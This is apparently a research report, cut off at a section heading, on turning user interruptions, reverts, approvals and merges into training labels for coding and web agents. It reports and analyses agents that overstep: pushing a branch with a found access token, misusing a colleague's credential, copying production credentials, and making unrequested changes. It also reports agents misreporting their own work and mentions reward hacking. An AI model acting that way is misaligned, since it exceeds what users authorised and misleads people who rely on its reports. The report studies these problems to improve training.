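# User Interruptions, Reverts and Acceptances as Training Labels for AI Agents

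## What an approval label is, and what an agent's log can show

An approval label records whether a user found an AI agent's action acceptable. The developer infers the label from the user's behaviour instead of asking for a rating. For example, the user may have allowed a command, stopped the agent halfway, kept the code it wrote, or undone that code a week later. This kind of evidence is called implicit feedback, and search engines have long used it, treating a click on a result as a sign that the result was useful. It has a further use with agents, which take many steps that their users never explicitly requested. This report calls that initiative, and a developer who wants an agent to take only the welcome steps needs a way to identify them.

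### How a coding agent works

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) defines an agent as an AI system with tools that let it take actions. Most of the public evidence concerns agents that write software. The user types a request in ordinary language, and a language model responds with tool calls, which are structured instructions to read a file, change one, run a command or fetch a web page. A surrounding program carries out each call and returns the result to the model, which produces the next call. Anthropic's guide to Claude Code, its coding agent, describes a cycle of gathering context, acting and verifying that repeats until the task is complete. A segment runs from the user's request to the agent's report that it has finished, and may contain dozens of calls.

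Before some calls, the program stops and shows a permission prompt, a request for the user to allow that one action. How often this happens depends on a setting. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code in Manual mode prompts the user before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network, but it reads files inside the project folder without asking. Recent versions start in auto mode instead, where a second model reviews actions in the user's place and most prompts are not shown.

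Programmers keep their code in a repository, usually managed with the version-control system Git. A diff is a line-by-line list of what changed between two versions. A commit is a saved version, and a branch is a named line of commits that lets someone work apart from the main copy. Pushing sends commits to a shared server and requires a credential, often an access token (a string of characters that works like a password). Programmers can undo a commit without erasing it. According to the Git manual, the revert command records new commits that reverse the effect of earlier ones. Here, "revert" means any undoing of a change the agent made, whether by that command or by hand.

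### The date-test case

Suppose a user in Manual mode asks an agent to fix a failing test that checks whether a program reads dates correctly. The agent repairs the date code and the test passes. It also upgrades the library the date code depends on, without being asked. Then it copies the work to a new branch and pushes that branch to the team's server, using an access token it found in a configuration file.

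The user approves 14 prompts: five for test runs, four for edits to the date code, two for the upgrade, and three for the commands that create the branch, commit to it and push it. They see a passing test and commit the repair and the upgrade separately. Two days later they revert the upgrade because it has broken the invoicing code, but they never notice the push.

Anthropic's monitoring documentation, which describes the records Claude Code can export to a customer's own monitoring system, gives a good idea of what a log of this session would contain. It is not evidence of what Anthropic trains on. For each permission decision, the record includes the tool's name, the outcome (accept or reject), and whether the user made the decision or it was automatic. By default, it omits the text of the command, so the push and a test run look the same in those fields, each a shell command that the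 user accepted. The user's revert is recorded in the repository's history, so a developer who has only the agent's log will not see it.

| Step | What the log and the repository contain | What the user would have said |
|---|---|---|
| Repairing the date code | Four accepted edits, five accepted test runs, a commit that stays in place | Yes, I asked for this |
| Upgrading the library | Two accepted actions, a commit, a revert two days later | No, invoicing needs the old version |
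| Reading the configuration file | An automatic acceptance, no prompt | Fine, as long as you only read the settings |
| Pushing the branch with the token | Three accepted commands and no later objection | No, and least of all with that token |

The obvious rule, which labels a step acceptable if it was accepted and never undone, would mislabel the push. The push would get the same positive label as the repair, although it is the step the user would have objected to most. The rule would label the repair correctly, and the upgrade too, because the upgrade was reverted.

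### What the label should measure

A developer wants to measure endorsement, which is the approval a user would give to an action if they saw and understood it. The user clicked through the prompt to approve the push without really seeing what they were approving. They did see the upgrade, and even gave it its own commit, but they did not understand what it would do to the invoices. A reasonable limit on "understood" is what a careful explanation could have told the user at the time. Without a limit, every step that turns out badly would count as one the user would have refused. The upgrade fails this test if the library's release notes listed the change that broke invoicing, but if nobody could have foreseen the breakage, the revert is only evidence of bad luck.

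*Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (Lim and Neo, 2026) studies a closely related notion, overeagerness, in which an agent goes beyond what a reasonable user would expect while pursuing that user's goals. One of its scenarios resembles the date-test case. The user asks for a push, the agent's own credential fails, and a colleague's valid credential is in a nearby file. Across the three models tested, the agent misused the colleague's credential in between 1 and 6 of every 100 sessions. Endorsement differs from this standard because it depends on the particular user, who may be pleased by a step that would surprise a reasonable user.

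In an agent's log, whether the user endorsed an action is most easily confused with whether the agent did the task correctly. *SNARE* (Qu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) separates the two by giving each run of a coding agent independent yes-or-no verdicts on whether it completed the task and whether it overreached. In the paper's main example, the user asks only for a database migration, and the agent completes it but also opens a file of production credentials and copies one into the migration script, so both verdicts are yes. Conversely, a user who discards a buggy repair may have been quite happy for the agent to attempt it. Overreach occurred in 19.51% of the paper's 10,000 runs, but the method steers towards scenarios that provoke it, so the figure is a poor guide to ordinary use.

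Users are usually satisfied or dissatisfied with a session as a whole. In *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) had a language model rate the success of recorded coding sessions from 0 to 100, and 87.5% scored 50 or higher. In the same data, users answered 45.7% of turns with pushback, a message that corrects or rejects the agent's work or reports a failure in it. A session can evidently go well overall even when the user objects to much of what happened in it. In the date-test case, the user leaves satisfied, even though they would have refused two of the steps.

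Authorisation depends on what the user actually permitted. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) scripted a day of 18 agent actions to study how people supervise agents. Seven of the actions went beyond the day's stated goals, including telephoning the airport and reading the user's bank activity to help with a trip budget. Some users might welcome the phone call, but the task never authorised it. In the push example, by contrast, the user formally permitted the command by pressing "Yes" but did not endorse it. It is doubtful whether that permission extended to a token that nobody gave the agent.

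The wording of a request strongly affects what agents do. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) compared versions of the same tasks with and without a statement of consent, and found that removing the statement raised the rate of out-of-scope actions by 11.9 to 17.2 percentage points, depending on the model. A label that ignores the wording of the request lumps together steps the user had ruled out and steps the user had not mentioned.

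### How a label becomes training

Fine-tuning is the most direct use of these labels. A language model assigns a probability to every possible continuation of a text, including tool calls. Fine-tuning adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine those probabilities, so that chosen examples become more likely. The developer collects actions with positive labels, each with the context x in which the agent took it, and trains the model to reduce −log π(a | x), where π(a | x) is the probability the model gives to action a in that context. The developer discards actions with negative labels or, in some methods, uses each as the worse action in a pair. If the push has a positive label, fine-tuning makes the model more likely to push with a found token the next time one is available.

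A reward model is a second model that learns to predict the label. It takes a context and an action and returns a number p between 0 and 1. Training reduces −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)], where y is 1 for a positive label and 0 for a negative one. The model is useful because it can score actions that no user ever judged. But p estimates only the chance of a positive label, which a user can give without endorsing the action. If users approve pushes out of habit, the reward model will score pushes highly.

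In reinforcement learning, the model's actions receive a numerical reward, and training adjusts the weights to make higher-reward actions more likely. The reward can come from a reward model or directly from users' recorded responses. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes the direct approach in the live training of Cursor's coding model. Because the model is no longer copying examples, it can learn behaviour that appears in none of them, including reward hacking, which raises the reward without serving its purpose. A single reward for a whole segment also doesn't identify which step deserves the credit, so training makes the repair, the upgrade and the push all more likely or all less likely.

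### Why developers want these signals

The obvious reason to use interruptions, reverts and acceptances as training labels is that there are so many of them. The dataset of Baumann and colleagues comes only from open-source developers who agreed to publish their sessions, yet it holds more than 229,000 user prompts and 2 million tool calls. A company with its own product has far more data. Anthropic sampled 500,000 interruptions for a single table of reasons why people interrupt Claude Code. Paying reviewers to judge that many actions would cost a great deal, and the reviewers would not know the projects.

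The tasks are also real. Developers mostly train coding models in simulated environments, and Jackson and colleagues argue that a computer is much easier to simulate than its user. Measurements of simulated users support this. In *SWE-WhatIf*, Kim, Wu and Kim (2026) replayed recorded sessions with new agents and had several simulators play the user. One simulator worked from a conditional script of the real user's messages and had nothing suitable to send when the new agent departed from the recording. In 96.1% of its replays, it at some point passively accepted what the agent had done or told it to continue. Their own simulator did so in only 5.62% of replays, but in 52.2% it asked for extra work that the real user had never requested. Training an agent with the scripted simulator would teach it that users accept nearly anything.

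Using data from real users removes that error because it records what they actually did, but what they meant by it still has to be inferred. In the date-test case, the recorded behaviour is genuine, yet the obvious reading of it is wrong about the push.

### Four moments at which a signal can arise

Before the agent acts, the user can answer a permission prompt or approve a plan. A prompt ties the answer to one identifiable action more clearly than any other signal does, and a refusal both records the objection and prevents the harm. However, the user has to judge a proposed command without seeing its result. All 14 answers in the date-test case were given at this stage. They are weak evidence, because users approve 97% of permission prompts in Claude Code, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). In auto mode the user would have given even fewer answers,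 because ordinary pushes to the current repository run without a prompt.

The user can interrupt the agent while it works, but they have to be watching and have little time to act. Anthropic put the median turn in Claude Code at about 45 seconds in early 2026. The log also records when the user interrupted, but not what they objected to. If the user had stopped the agent while the new library was downloading, the log would place the interruption next to the upgrade, even though the user might only have been tired of waiting.

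At review, the agent has finished and the user decides what to do with the work. They may read the diff, send a correction, commit, or go back to an earlier state. According to Anthropic's page on checkpoints, Claude Code saves the state of the code before each user prompt so that the user can go back to it. But according to Anthropic's glossary, going back does not undo a shell command's changes to a file unless the agent had already used its editing tools on that file. In the date-test case, going back would have restored the old date code, but it might have left parts of the upgrade in place and would not have changed the branch on the server. Reading the diff would not have revealed the push, because a diff lists changes to files and a push changes none of the project's files.

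Later, someone reverts the code, rewrites it or leaves it in place. By then the user knows how the change turned out, which they could not know at the approval prompt. In the date-test case, the only objection was the revert of the upgrade. It came two days after the session, in a different system, and a developer would have to trace it back to two of the 14 approvals. Nobody reverted the push. The branch is still on the server, and nobody has had a reason to look at it because it broke nothing.

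## What interruptions, refusals, reverts and acceptances each record

The user in the date-test case gave two kinds of signal, approvals and a revert. Other users refuse a command, reject a plan, stop the agent, finish the job themselves or write back to complain. Before turning any of these signals into a label, a developer needs to know what the user had seen at that point, how closely the signal can be tied to one action, how long it takes to arrive, and what else could have caused it. Many of the other causes involve no objection to what the agent did.

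| Signal | What the user has seen | What it points to | When it arrives | Causes other than a verdict on the action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refused prompt | The proposed action, without its result | One action | Before the action | The user prefers to run it themselves |
| Rejected plan | A description of the intended steps | The whole plan | Before any change | The user wants to add a detail |
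| Interruption | Whatever the agent has shown so far | The current step or any earlier one | During the turn | Slowness, a new idea, enough help already |
| Takeover | The work so far | The rest of the task | During or after the turn | The user is faster, or wants to do the last step |
| Pushback | The agent's report, perhaps the result | Whatever the message mentions | After the turn | The user has changed the requirements |
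| Immediate undo | Usually the diff | A block, a file or everything | Within minutes | Comparing versions, a slip on the keyboard |
| Later revert | The change in use | A commit, often with several actions in it | Days or weeks later | A cancelled feature, an unforeseeable fault |
| Explicit accept | At best the diff | A block, a file or everything | Within minutes | Clearing buttons off the screen |
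| Commit without accept | Possibly nothing | Every change in the commit | Minutes to days later | Saving unfinished work |

### Refused prompts and rejected plans

Of all the ways a user can object, refusing a permission prompt most clearly identifies a single action, but the reason is usually missing. The user may think the command is dangerous, prefer to run it in their own terminal, or want to explain something first.

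Logs differ in how much detail they keep about each decision. Anthropic's documented monitoring records label each permission decision with one of six sources. "user_reject" means the user said no, while "user_abort", judging by its name, means the user backed out of the prompt. "user_temporary" and "user_permanent" appear to distinguish one-time approval from a standing rule, and "config" and "hook" mark decisions made by settings or a script. A developer who keeps only "accept" or "reject" cannot tell these sources apart, and will count an action allowed by a month-old rule as if the user had just reviewed it.

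In plan mode, a coding agent writes a plan and waits for the user to approve it before changing anything. Rejecting the plan blocks every step but does not show which one the user objected to. If the agent in the date-test case had proposed the repair and the library upgrade together, a user who wanted only the repair might have rejected both.

Rejected plans can also be recorded as interruptions. In Baumann and colleagues' SWE-chat dataset, the call to exit plan mode makes up only about 0.1% of all tool calls, but it was the last call before 14.7% of interruptions. Users evidently often step in when the agent is about to move from planning to execution. In these cases, a rule that marks the last action before an interruption as unacceptable would penalise the agent for presenting its plan, which is the purpose of plan mode.

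### Why users interrupt

The largest published set of reasons for interruptions comes from Anthropic's February 2026 analysis of Claude Code. The researchers used Claude to examine 500,000 interruptions and the surrounding sessions, and grouped similar reasons. In 32% of cases the user supplied missing technical context or a correction. In 17% Claude was slow, hanging or excessive. In 7% the user had enough help to continue alone, and in another 7% they wanted to take the next step themselves, such as testing or committing. In 5% they changed the requirements.

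None of these five reasons is that the agent acted without permission. Three of them, 19% in total, involve no fault, because the user had enough help, wanted to take the next step themselves, or changed the requirements. The "excessive" group could include agents that did more than the user asked, but it also includes agents that were only slow. The corrections probably include some users who told the agent to leave a file alone and others who told it which version of a library the project uses.

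The five shares add up to 68%, and Anthropic does not list the smaller groups that presumably make up the rest. In the published figures, no interruptions clearly indicate overstepping, 19% clearly do not, and the other 81% might. A developer who treats every interruption as a complaint of overreach would therefore be wrong at least 19% of the time, and the published figures give no grounds for expecting that label to be right for most of the rest. The figures also depend on a model's interpretation of why people stopped it, and privacy rules kept the researchers from inspecting the underlying sessions by hand.

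Developers mention scope much more often when asked directly. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 users of coding agents in August and September 2026. The most common reason for intervening was that the agent had misunderstood the task or headed in the wrong direction (65%), followed by a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%) and changes beyond the request (51%). Fewer intervened because the agent was about to modify files it should not touch (35%) or run a risky command (34%).

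These percentages are shares of developers, who could each choose several reasons. A developer who stopped an agent from deleting a folder once counts the same as one who does it every day, so half of developers could have intervened over scope even if few interruptions concerned it. The survey does suggest that the objection to unrequested changes reflects a lasting preference. Of those who had intervened over such changes, 59% wanted the agent to check in when it departed from the original plan, compared with 34% of the others.

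The record of an interruption also depends on which button the user presses. VS Code, Microsoft's code editor, offers "Steer with Message", which lets the current tool call finish before the agent turns to the new message, and "Stop and Send", which cancels the request at once. If the date-test user had tried to halt the library upgrade with the steering button, the log would show a completed installation followed by a message, as though the user had objected to the result. Neither button undoes finished work, so an edit the user tried to stop too late may stay in the project and later look like one they chose to keep.

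### Interruptions and questions in SWE-chat

SWE-chat lets outsiders examine interruptions in full transcripts. The developers it covers opted in by installing Entire.io, an open-source tool that saves their coding sessions to a separate branch of a public repository. The tool links each saved session to a commit and records which lines the human wrote and which the agent wrote. Baumann and colleagues search GitHub for repositories with these records and remove personal details and credentials before releasing the data.

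By September 2026 the dataset contained almost 18,000 sessions from 707 repositories and 589 users. About 69% of the sessions come from Claude Code, and about 16% come from Entire.io's own repository. The dataset covers early adopters working in public, and it omits sessions whose output the user abandoned entirely, because the tool never commits their logs.

These users interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns, close to the 5% that Anthropic reports for new users of Claude Code. In 45.7% of turns, they objected to or corrected the agent's work after it had finished, which Baumann and colleagues count separately as pushback. Pushback was about ten times as common as interruption, so a developer who collects only interruptions will miss most of the dissatisfaction in the log.

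An interruption can be informative when the log includes what the user did next. In one of the paper's examples, a user asked the agent to update a README, but the agent began running installation commands in the shell. The user stopped it and repeated the original request word for word. The repetition makes a change of mind very unlikely and suggests that the user thought the request had been clear enough the first time. The user must have been objecting to the installation commands, although the log doesn't show whether they minded the installation itself or only the delay to the README.

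Anthropic found that Claude Code stops to ask for clarification more often than users interrupt it, but in SWE-chat it stopped to ask in about 1.4% of turns, well below the interruption rate. Baumann and colleagues call the gap surprising.

The two counts probably differ because they cover different things. Anthropic had Claude judge why it had stopped in 500,000 completed turns. The reasons include offering a choice between approaches (35%), requesting missing credentials or access (12%) and seeking approval before an action (11%). Baumann and colleagues illustrate their SWE-chat count with AskUserQuestion, a tool that shows the user a question with options. If their count includes only calls to that tool, it omits questions that agents ask in ordinary messages, such as "Shall I push this?"

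The users and dates differ too. SWE-chat's most common type of user gives precise, technical instructions, which leaves the agent less to ask about. Its sessions run from January to September 2026, while Anthropic's data end early that year. Nobody has tested how much of the gap each difference explains. The counting rule matters most for labelling, because answering "yes" to a plain-text question approves an action just as clicking a prompt does, but a log of formal prompts will not include that answer.

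### Pushback and takeover

Pushback comes after the agent has reported back, so the user has normally seen at least that report and may have tried the result. Its wording determines how precisely it identifies an action, with "you changed the wrong file" being more specific than "no". Of the kinds of pushback that Baumann and colleagues distinguish, a rejection, such as a request to revert the last change, is closest to refusing something the agent did. A failure report may be about a step that the user wanted the agent to try.

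Corrections are the broadest group. The model that sorted the messages was instructed to count a change of requirements or scope as a correction, with the example of a user who decides on second thoughts to skip the tests. The pushback rate therefore includes messages from users who changed their minds about work the agent had done properly. The rate is also approximate, since the model agreed with human annotators on whether a message was pushback in only 79 of 100 test cases.

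Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, examined what users were objecting to. They used a language model to extract 16,118 episodes of pushback from 20,574 sessions, of which 5,785 came from an earlier release of SWE-chat. Two experts checked 200 of the episodes and judged 93% to be genuine. An episode could have more than one label:

| What went wrong | Share of episodes |
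|---|---|
| The agent broke an explicit constraint | 38.33% |
| It misread what the developer wanted | 26.95% |
| It misreported its own work | 22.58% |
| It wrote faulty code | 17.82% |
| It misdiagnosed the project | 11.56% |
| It went beyond the request on its own initiative | 10.20% |
| It made an operational error, such as a malformed command | 2.87% |

Counted narrowly, about one episode in ten involves the agent doing more than the user asked, typically by changing the code when the user only wanted an explanation. Including actions that the user had expressly ruled out could raise the share to as much as 49%. But broken constraints also include lapses that have little to do with overstepping, such as asking for confirmation after the user has told the agent not to. These proportions are much more useful to a developer than the published reasons for interruptions, although they cover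 only objections that someone put into words.

Users can also take over and do the work themselves. Tang and colleagues could count a takeover only when the developer mentioned it in a later message. Takeovers accounted for 5.52% of the 1,504 episodes with a visible resolution, or about 83 cases. The rate was highest for overreach, at 13.33%, probably because clicking undo is easier than describing a rollback in a prompt. The comparison is uncertain with so few cases, but if it holds, users are especially likely to deal with unrequested work by hand, and a label built from messages alone will miss some of it.

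Small coding errors may go unrecorded even more often. Tang and colleagues expect users to fix many of these in the editor without comment, but users tend to reply when the agent overreaches or breaks a constraint. Some takeovers involve no complaint, such as the 7% of interruptions in which the user just wanted to do the next step themselves.

### Undo, accept and commit

An immediate undo can be almost as precise as a refused prompt, and the user can see the finished edit before deciding. According to VS Code's *Review and revert agent changes*, the user can select "Keep" or "Undo" for an individual change, a file or all pending edits. Undoing one block is good evidence that the user didn't want that block. Undoing everything in the date-test case would have rejected the repair along with the other changes, and a mistyped keyboard shortcut can have the same effect.

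The review list also omits changes made through terminal commands, because VS Code tracks only the edits an agent makes with supported editing tools. If the date-test agent had upgraded the library with a terminal command, the user couldn't have undone the upgrade from the list, so the developer could have learned nothing about it from the absence of an undo.

Someone who reverts a change later knows more about how it turned out, but they may be a colleague who never saw the session, and they may be reverting it only because the feature was dropped. A revert also usually applies to a whole commit, which can contain the results of dozens of tool calls.

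Acceptance depends even more on the interface. In March 2025, GitHub (2025) announced new names for the review buttons in its coding assistant Copilot, "Keep" and "Undo", to better reflect what they do. Google's Antigravity editor still used the older wording when one user, ivan_terrible, asked in *Purpose of accept/reject in editor view* how accepting a change differed from ignoring it, since the code was already in the file and a commit would include it either way. According to the reply, rejecting removes the change and tells the agent that its suggestion was wrong. The reply listed no further effect of accepting. A user who understands this has no practical reason to press accept, so a change they read carefully and liked may never receive a positive label.

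Other editors record acceptances that users never expressly gave. In VS Code, staging a change (selecting it for the next commit) counts as keeping it. VS Code's *AI settings reference* also lists an option, off by default, that accepts edits after a delay. Cursor has a setting that accepts all changes when the user commits them. In *Auto-Accept on Commit does not Work*, a bug report on Cursor's forum, a user complained that the setting failed and that they had to clear the edits by hand. Anyone who presses "keep all" in that situation is clearing edits they have already committed, so the click adds no new judgement.

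Some interfaces have offered no such button for individual changes. In *Feature request*, a post on OpenAI's community forum, a user of the Codex extension for VS Code asked for the block-by-block controls that Copilot already had.

Four developers could therefore read the same diff, approve it and commit it, yet leave four different records. Staging in VS Code would mark the edits as kept. Antigravity might record a commit but no accept. Cursor might add an automatic acceptance, and the Codex extension, as that user found it, would have had no per-block decision to record. Acceptance rates from different products aren't comparable, and a redesign can change one product's rate even when the agent stays the same. At a minimum, an AI developer should record whether each acceptance came from a click, a staging action, a timer or a commit.

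### When there is nothing to revert

A computer-use agent operates a browser or desktop by clicking, typing and scrolling. Some of its actions can't be undone, such as sending an email that the recipient has already read. If it buys shoes the user didn't want, the user can at best cancel the order or return them, but people also return shoes they meant to buy because they don't fit.

Irreversible actions are rare so far. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of the tool calls on its public API appeared irreversible, in a sample where nearly half the calls came from software engineering. Coding agents take some of these actions too. Tang and colleagues found 11 episodes of damage that was hard to reverse, and five of them affected something outside the project and the user's own environment. Checkpoints in VS Code don't reverse changes to external services.

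When an action cannot be undone, the user's clearest objections come before it happens. Anthropic's Cowork, an agent for office work, can export a record of whether the user approved each action, rejected it or had already given a permission that let it start automatically. A shared identifier links all the events that follow from one prompt, so a developer can trace a sent email back to the request behind it. The record would not include an apology that the user later sent the recipient from their own mail program.

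Users can also take control while the agent is working. *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues, 2026) studies when people do this. Its dataset, CowCorpus, contains 400 web tasks that 20 participants carried out with an agent in their browser. Half were standard tasks, such as finding a round trip from Phoenix to Miami for under $2,000, and the participants chose the rest. The agent highlighted each proposed click or entry on the page, and the user could let it continue, pause it or take over at any point. On average, users performed 1.6 of the 8.7 steps in a standard task and 0.9 of the 7.0 steps in a task they chose.

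Participants gave three broad kinds of reason. They corrected errors, for example when the agent chose a location filter before it had finished searching for the product. They enforced preferences, including some they had never stated. A user who asked for toothpaste, for instance, might think to name a brand only after seeing the agent choose another one. They also helped the agent through pages it could not handle, such as those with dropdown menus or captchas, the puzzles websites use to block automated programs. This third kind includes taking control in advance to prevent a mistake, especially an irreversible one.

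Users take over from an agent for different reasons, which a single label for all takeovers would mix up. A user who solves a captcha wants the agent to continue, but one who takes the mouse just before a purchase may be refusing the purchase or may want to make it personally. The user's next few steps can help to separate refusal from a wish to make the purchase personally, since someone who then buys the same item from the same page evidently did not object to buying it.

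Guo and colleagues also measured how often users gave control back to the agent. For a user with M interventions, the handback rate is (1/M) Σ b, where b is 1 if the agent takes at least one action after an intervention and 0 otherwise. A high rate suggests that the user made brief corrections and still trusted the agent with the task. A low rate is harder to interpret, because b is also 0 when no steps remain, as when the agent fills in a whole form and the user then presses "submit".

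Participants fell into four groups according to their handback rate and how often, how much and how late they intervened. "Collaborative" users stepped in early and regularly returned control. "Hands-on" users intervened often and alternated with the agent. "Takeover" users intervened rarely and late, then tended to finish the task themselves. "Hands-off" users had no recorded interventions, so the researchers left them out when training models to predict when people step in. A developer can't tell from these users' records which of the agent's actions they welcomed. The groups are tentative because there were only 20 participants, but the same takeover means different things from different people.

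Predicting these interventions was difficult. The best model that Guo and colleagues trained was right on 85.3% of steps, the same as a rule that never predicts an intervention. It caught about 8 of the 37 interventions in the test data, and half of the interventions it predicted did not happen. The paper's headline improvement of 61 to 63 percentage points is over untrained versions of the models, which were right on fewer than a quarter of steps. Even so, 16 people who tried an agent that asked for help only at the predicted moments rated it 36.8% higher, on average, than participants had rated the original. The comparison is rough, because 12 of the 16 had never used the original.

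Users can miss important details while watching an agent work. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), participants supervised agents on websites with dark patterns, which are designs that manipulate people into choices they would not otherwise make. Supervision made participants less likely to fall for the manipulation in 14 of 16 tasks, but it also narrowed their attention and made them less aware of the manipulation. The split screen common in these agents made them divide their attention between the agent's written plan and its live actions. A user who lets a flight booking go through may have been reading the plan and missed that the agent left the travel insurance box ticked.

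## Tracing kept or reverted code back to the agent's actions

A merge or a revert usually applies to many changes at once, often long after the agent made them. On shared projects, programmers propose changes in a pull request, which is a request to merge the commits on one branch into the main copy. Reviewers can comment on it and add their own commits before merging or closing it. One pull request may contain work from several conversations with an agent. If reviewers merge it, the agent's developer learns that the result was good enough, but not which actions contributed to it. In reinforcement learning, working out which actions led to a result is called the credit assignment problem.

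In *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe one way to handle this tracing problem. They trained a critic on real conversations with OpenHands, an open platform for coding agents. The critic is a model that reads the record of an agent's work and predicts whether the work will succeed.

### From the pull request back to the segment

The researchers first split each conversation into segments that end when the agent calls the "finish" tool. OpenHands condenses older messages when a conversation grows too long, so they also treat a sudden change in the retained messages as a boundary.

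The researchers then link commits to segments. When an agent commits code, Git prints a confirmation containing the commit's identifier. They search the agent's tool outputs for these confirmations and match the identifiers to commits in the pull request. They ignore identifiers that appear outside a confirmation, since the agent may have been looking through old commits. If the evidence is ambiguous, they leave the segment unlabelled, because a wrong link would credit the agent with someone else's work.

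The chain from pull request to commits to segments yields two labels. The merge label is yes or no, and every segment linked to the pull request inherits it. Code survival is calculated for each segment separately:

survival(s) = Σ surviving lines(c) / Σ total lines(c)

Both sums run over the commits c that the researchers traced to segment s. Total lines are those the commit added or modified, and surviving lines are those still present in the pull request's final merged diff. A line counts as surviving only if its file path, type of change and text match a line in that diff.

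Suppose a pull request contains work from three segments, and the project merges it after some changes:

| Segment | Lines committed | Lines in the final diff | Survival | Merge label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repair the date code | 40 | 40 | 1.00 | Yes |
| Add a currency converter | 50 + 10 | 36 + 9 | 0.75 | Yes |
| Add extra logging | 20 | 0 | 0.00 | Yes |

The converter took two commits, so its survival is (36 + 9) / (50 + 10) = 0.75. The merge label is positive for all three segments, even though someone removed the logging before the merge. A segment in which the agent only answered a question has no commits, so it has no survival value.

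A developer needs a cut-off to turn survival into a yes-or-no label. Wang and colleagues tried a strict cut-off, which counts only a survival of exactly 1 as a success, and a lenient one, which counts anything from 0.5 upwards. The converter counts as a success only under the lenient cut-off.

### What merge and survival labels measure

Merge labels are easier to collect, but projects reject pull requests for many reasons unrelated to the agent. Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues read 353 rejected agent pull requests for *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) and found a clear failure by the agent in only 35.7%. Another 31.2% were rejected for workflow reasons, such as duplication or inactivity, and 33.1% had no visible reason. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) sorted 600 rejections and found that the most common reason was that reviewers had abandoned the pull request.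 Only 13 of the 600 involved problems such as ignoring a reviewer's instructions or not meeting the project's licence requirements. A rejection is therefore weak evidence that the agent did bad work, and even weaker evidence that it overstepped.

Positive merge labels have errors too. Peralta and colleagues found that 15.4% of 364 merged pull requests had needed feedback or commits from a reviewer. In one case, a reviewer corrected Copilot's code and then merged it. Under the merge label, the agent gets full credit for that pull request, whereas survival would fall with every line the reviewer replaced.

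Code can also survive because nobody looked at it closely, and merge labels have the same problem. According to *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (2026), projects merged 9.6% of agent pull requests within two minutes and with no recorded review or comment, compared with 2.9% of human ones.

Wang and colleagues measure survival only up to the merge, so they miss faults that people discover later. *Who Finishes the Job?* (Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett, 2026) followed 4,505 merged agent pull requests for 30 days and found that 4.5% received a fix for something the pull request had introduced. About half of the fixes arrived within a week. In the same repositories, the odds of such a fix were 1.62 times as high for agent pull requests as for human ones.

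A developer could wait 30 days and lower the label of any change that someone has since had to fix, but it is hard to link a fix to the change that made it necessary. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues searched for later fixes that edited one of the same files as an agent's pull request, and found at least one for 22.9% of the pull requests. After checking what the fixes did, they confirmed only about a fifth of those cases, so a rule that lowered the label whenever a later fix touched the same file would do so wrongly about four times out of five.

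The percentage of code that survives depends on which lines are counted. In the SWE-chat data, Baumann and colleagues report that 59.4% of all the code agents produced reached a commit, or 65.4% excluding lines that the agent itself overwrote first. With the lower figure, an agent scores worse for revising its own draft, which is often what the user wants. Wang and colleagues avoid some of this problem by counting only committed lines. However, if the agent commits a function and improves it in the next segment at the user's request, the earlier segment's survival rate still falls.

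*Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) tested how much the choice of analysis method can change the conclusion. The study followed 854,139 lines from 2,802 pull requests after they were merged, and varied nine choices, including how to track a line through moves and renames and whether to include generated files. When every line counted as independent evidence, 15 of 22 analyses found that people changed code by Devin, an agent that works with little supervision, sooner than human code. Only 3 did when the analysis accounted for lines in the same repository tending to change together. For agents under closer human supervision, mostly Copilot, the choices changed the size of the difference but hardly ever its direction.

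Some of the same choices affect survival up to the merge. For instance, Wang and colleagues match lines by file path, so moving a file to another folder before the merge would make its unchanged code count as lost.

### The 24 rubrics

The OpenHands data contain 151,837 segments from 38,241 conversations. Only 5,349 segments (4%) have a survival label and 9,750 (6%) have a merge label. The segments that lead to a traceable pull request are probably not typical of the rest.

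To learn something from the others, Wang and colleagues wrote 24 rubrics, or questions about what happened in a segment. Thirteen concern the agent's behaviour, such as whether it skipped reasonable tests. Nine concern the user's reaction, and two concern infrastructure faults. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 answered the questions from the transcript, including the user's next message if there was one. The researchers did not show o3 the merge and survival outcomes, so that its answers could not simply repeat them.

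The critic, a much smaller model, learns to predict both success and the rubric answers. It learns the rubric answers from every segment, but success only from the labelled ones. It takes about 1 second per segment, compared with 17 for o3, which is fast enough to run while an agent works.

Four of the rubrics bear directly on initiative. The last column of the table gives the difference in success rate between real segments with and without each one:

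| Rubric | Examples given to the annotating model | Difference in success |
|---|---|---|
| Scope creep | Adding a dashboard nobody asked for | +4 points |
| Risky action without permission | Pushing to the main branch, deleting existing files, altering credentials | +5 points |
| Acting on ambiguous requirements | Guessing a time zone or an error threshold | −1 point, within chance |
| Reversion request | The user asks the agent to undo or delete its work | −13 points |

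The result for reversion requests is unsurprising, since code that a user wants removed is less likely to be in the final diff. The first two rows are stranger, because segments in which the agent added unrequested features or took risky steps did slightly better than the others.

Segments in which the agent repeated the same failed action at least three times also did better, by 6 points. Users presumably didn't want that, so the better outcomes don't show that they welcomed overstepping either. Both behaviours may be more common in long tasks that users are determined to finish. Whatever the reason, a critic trained to predict these outcomes is unlikely to learn to give a lower score to an agent that oversteps.

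The rubric answers could supply the missing objection, but they have weaknesses. The paper's accuracy figures measure how well the critic reproduces o3's answers, not whether a person would agree with those answers. The critic also reads at most about 64,000 tokens (units of text somewhat shorter than a word). More than a tenth of segments are longer than that, and for these the critic drops the oldest text, which includes the user's request. Without the request, it is very difficult to tell whether the user asked for a step.

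### How well the critic predicts outcomes

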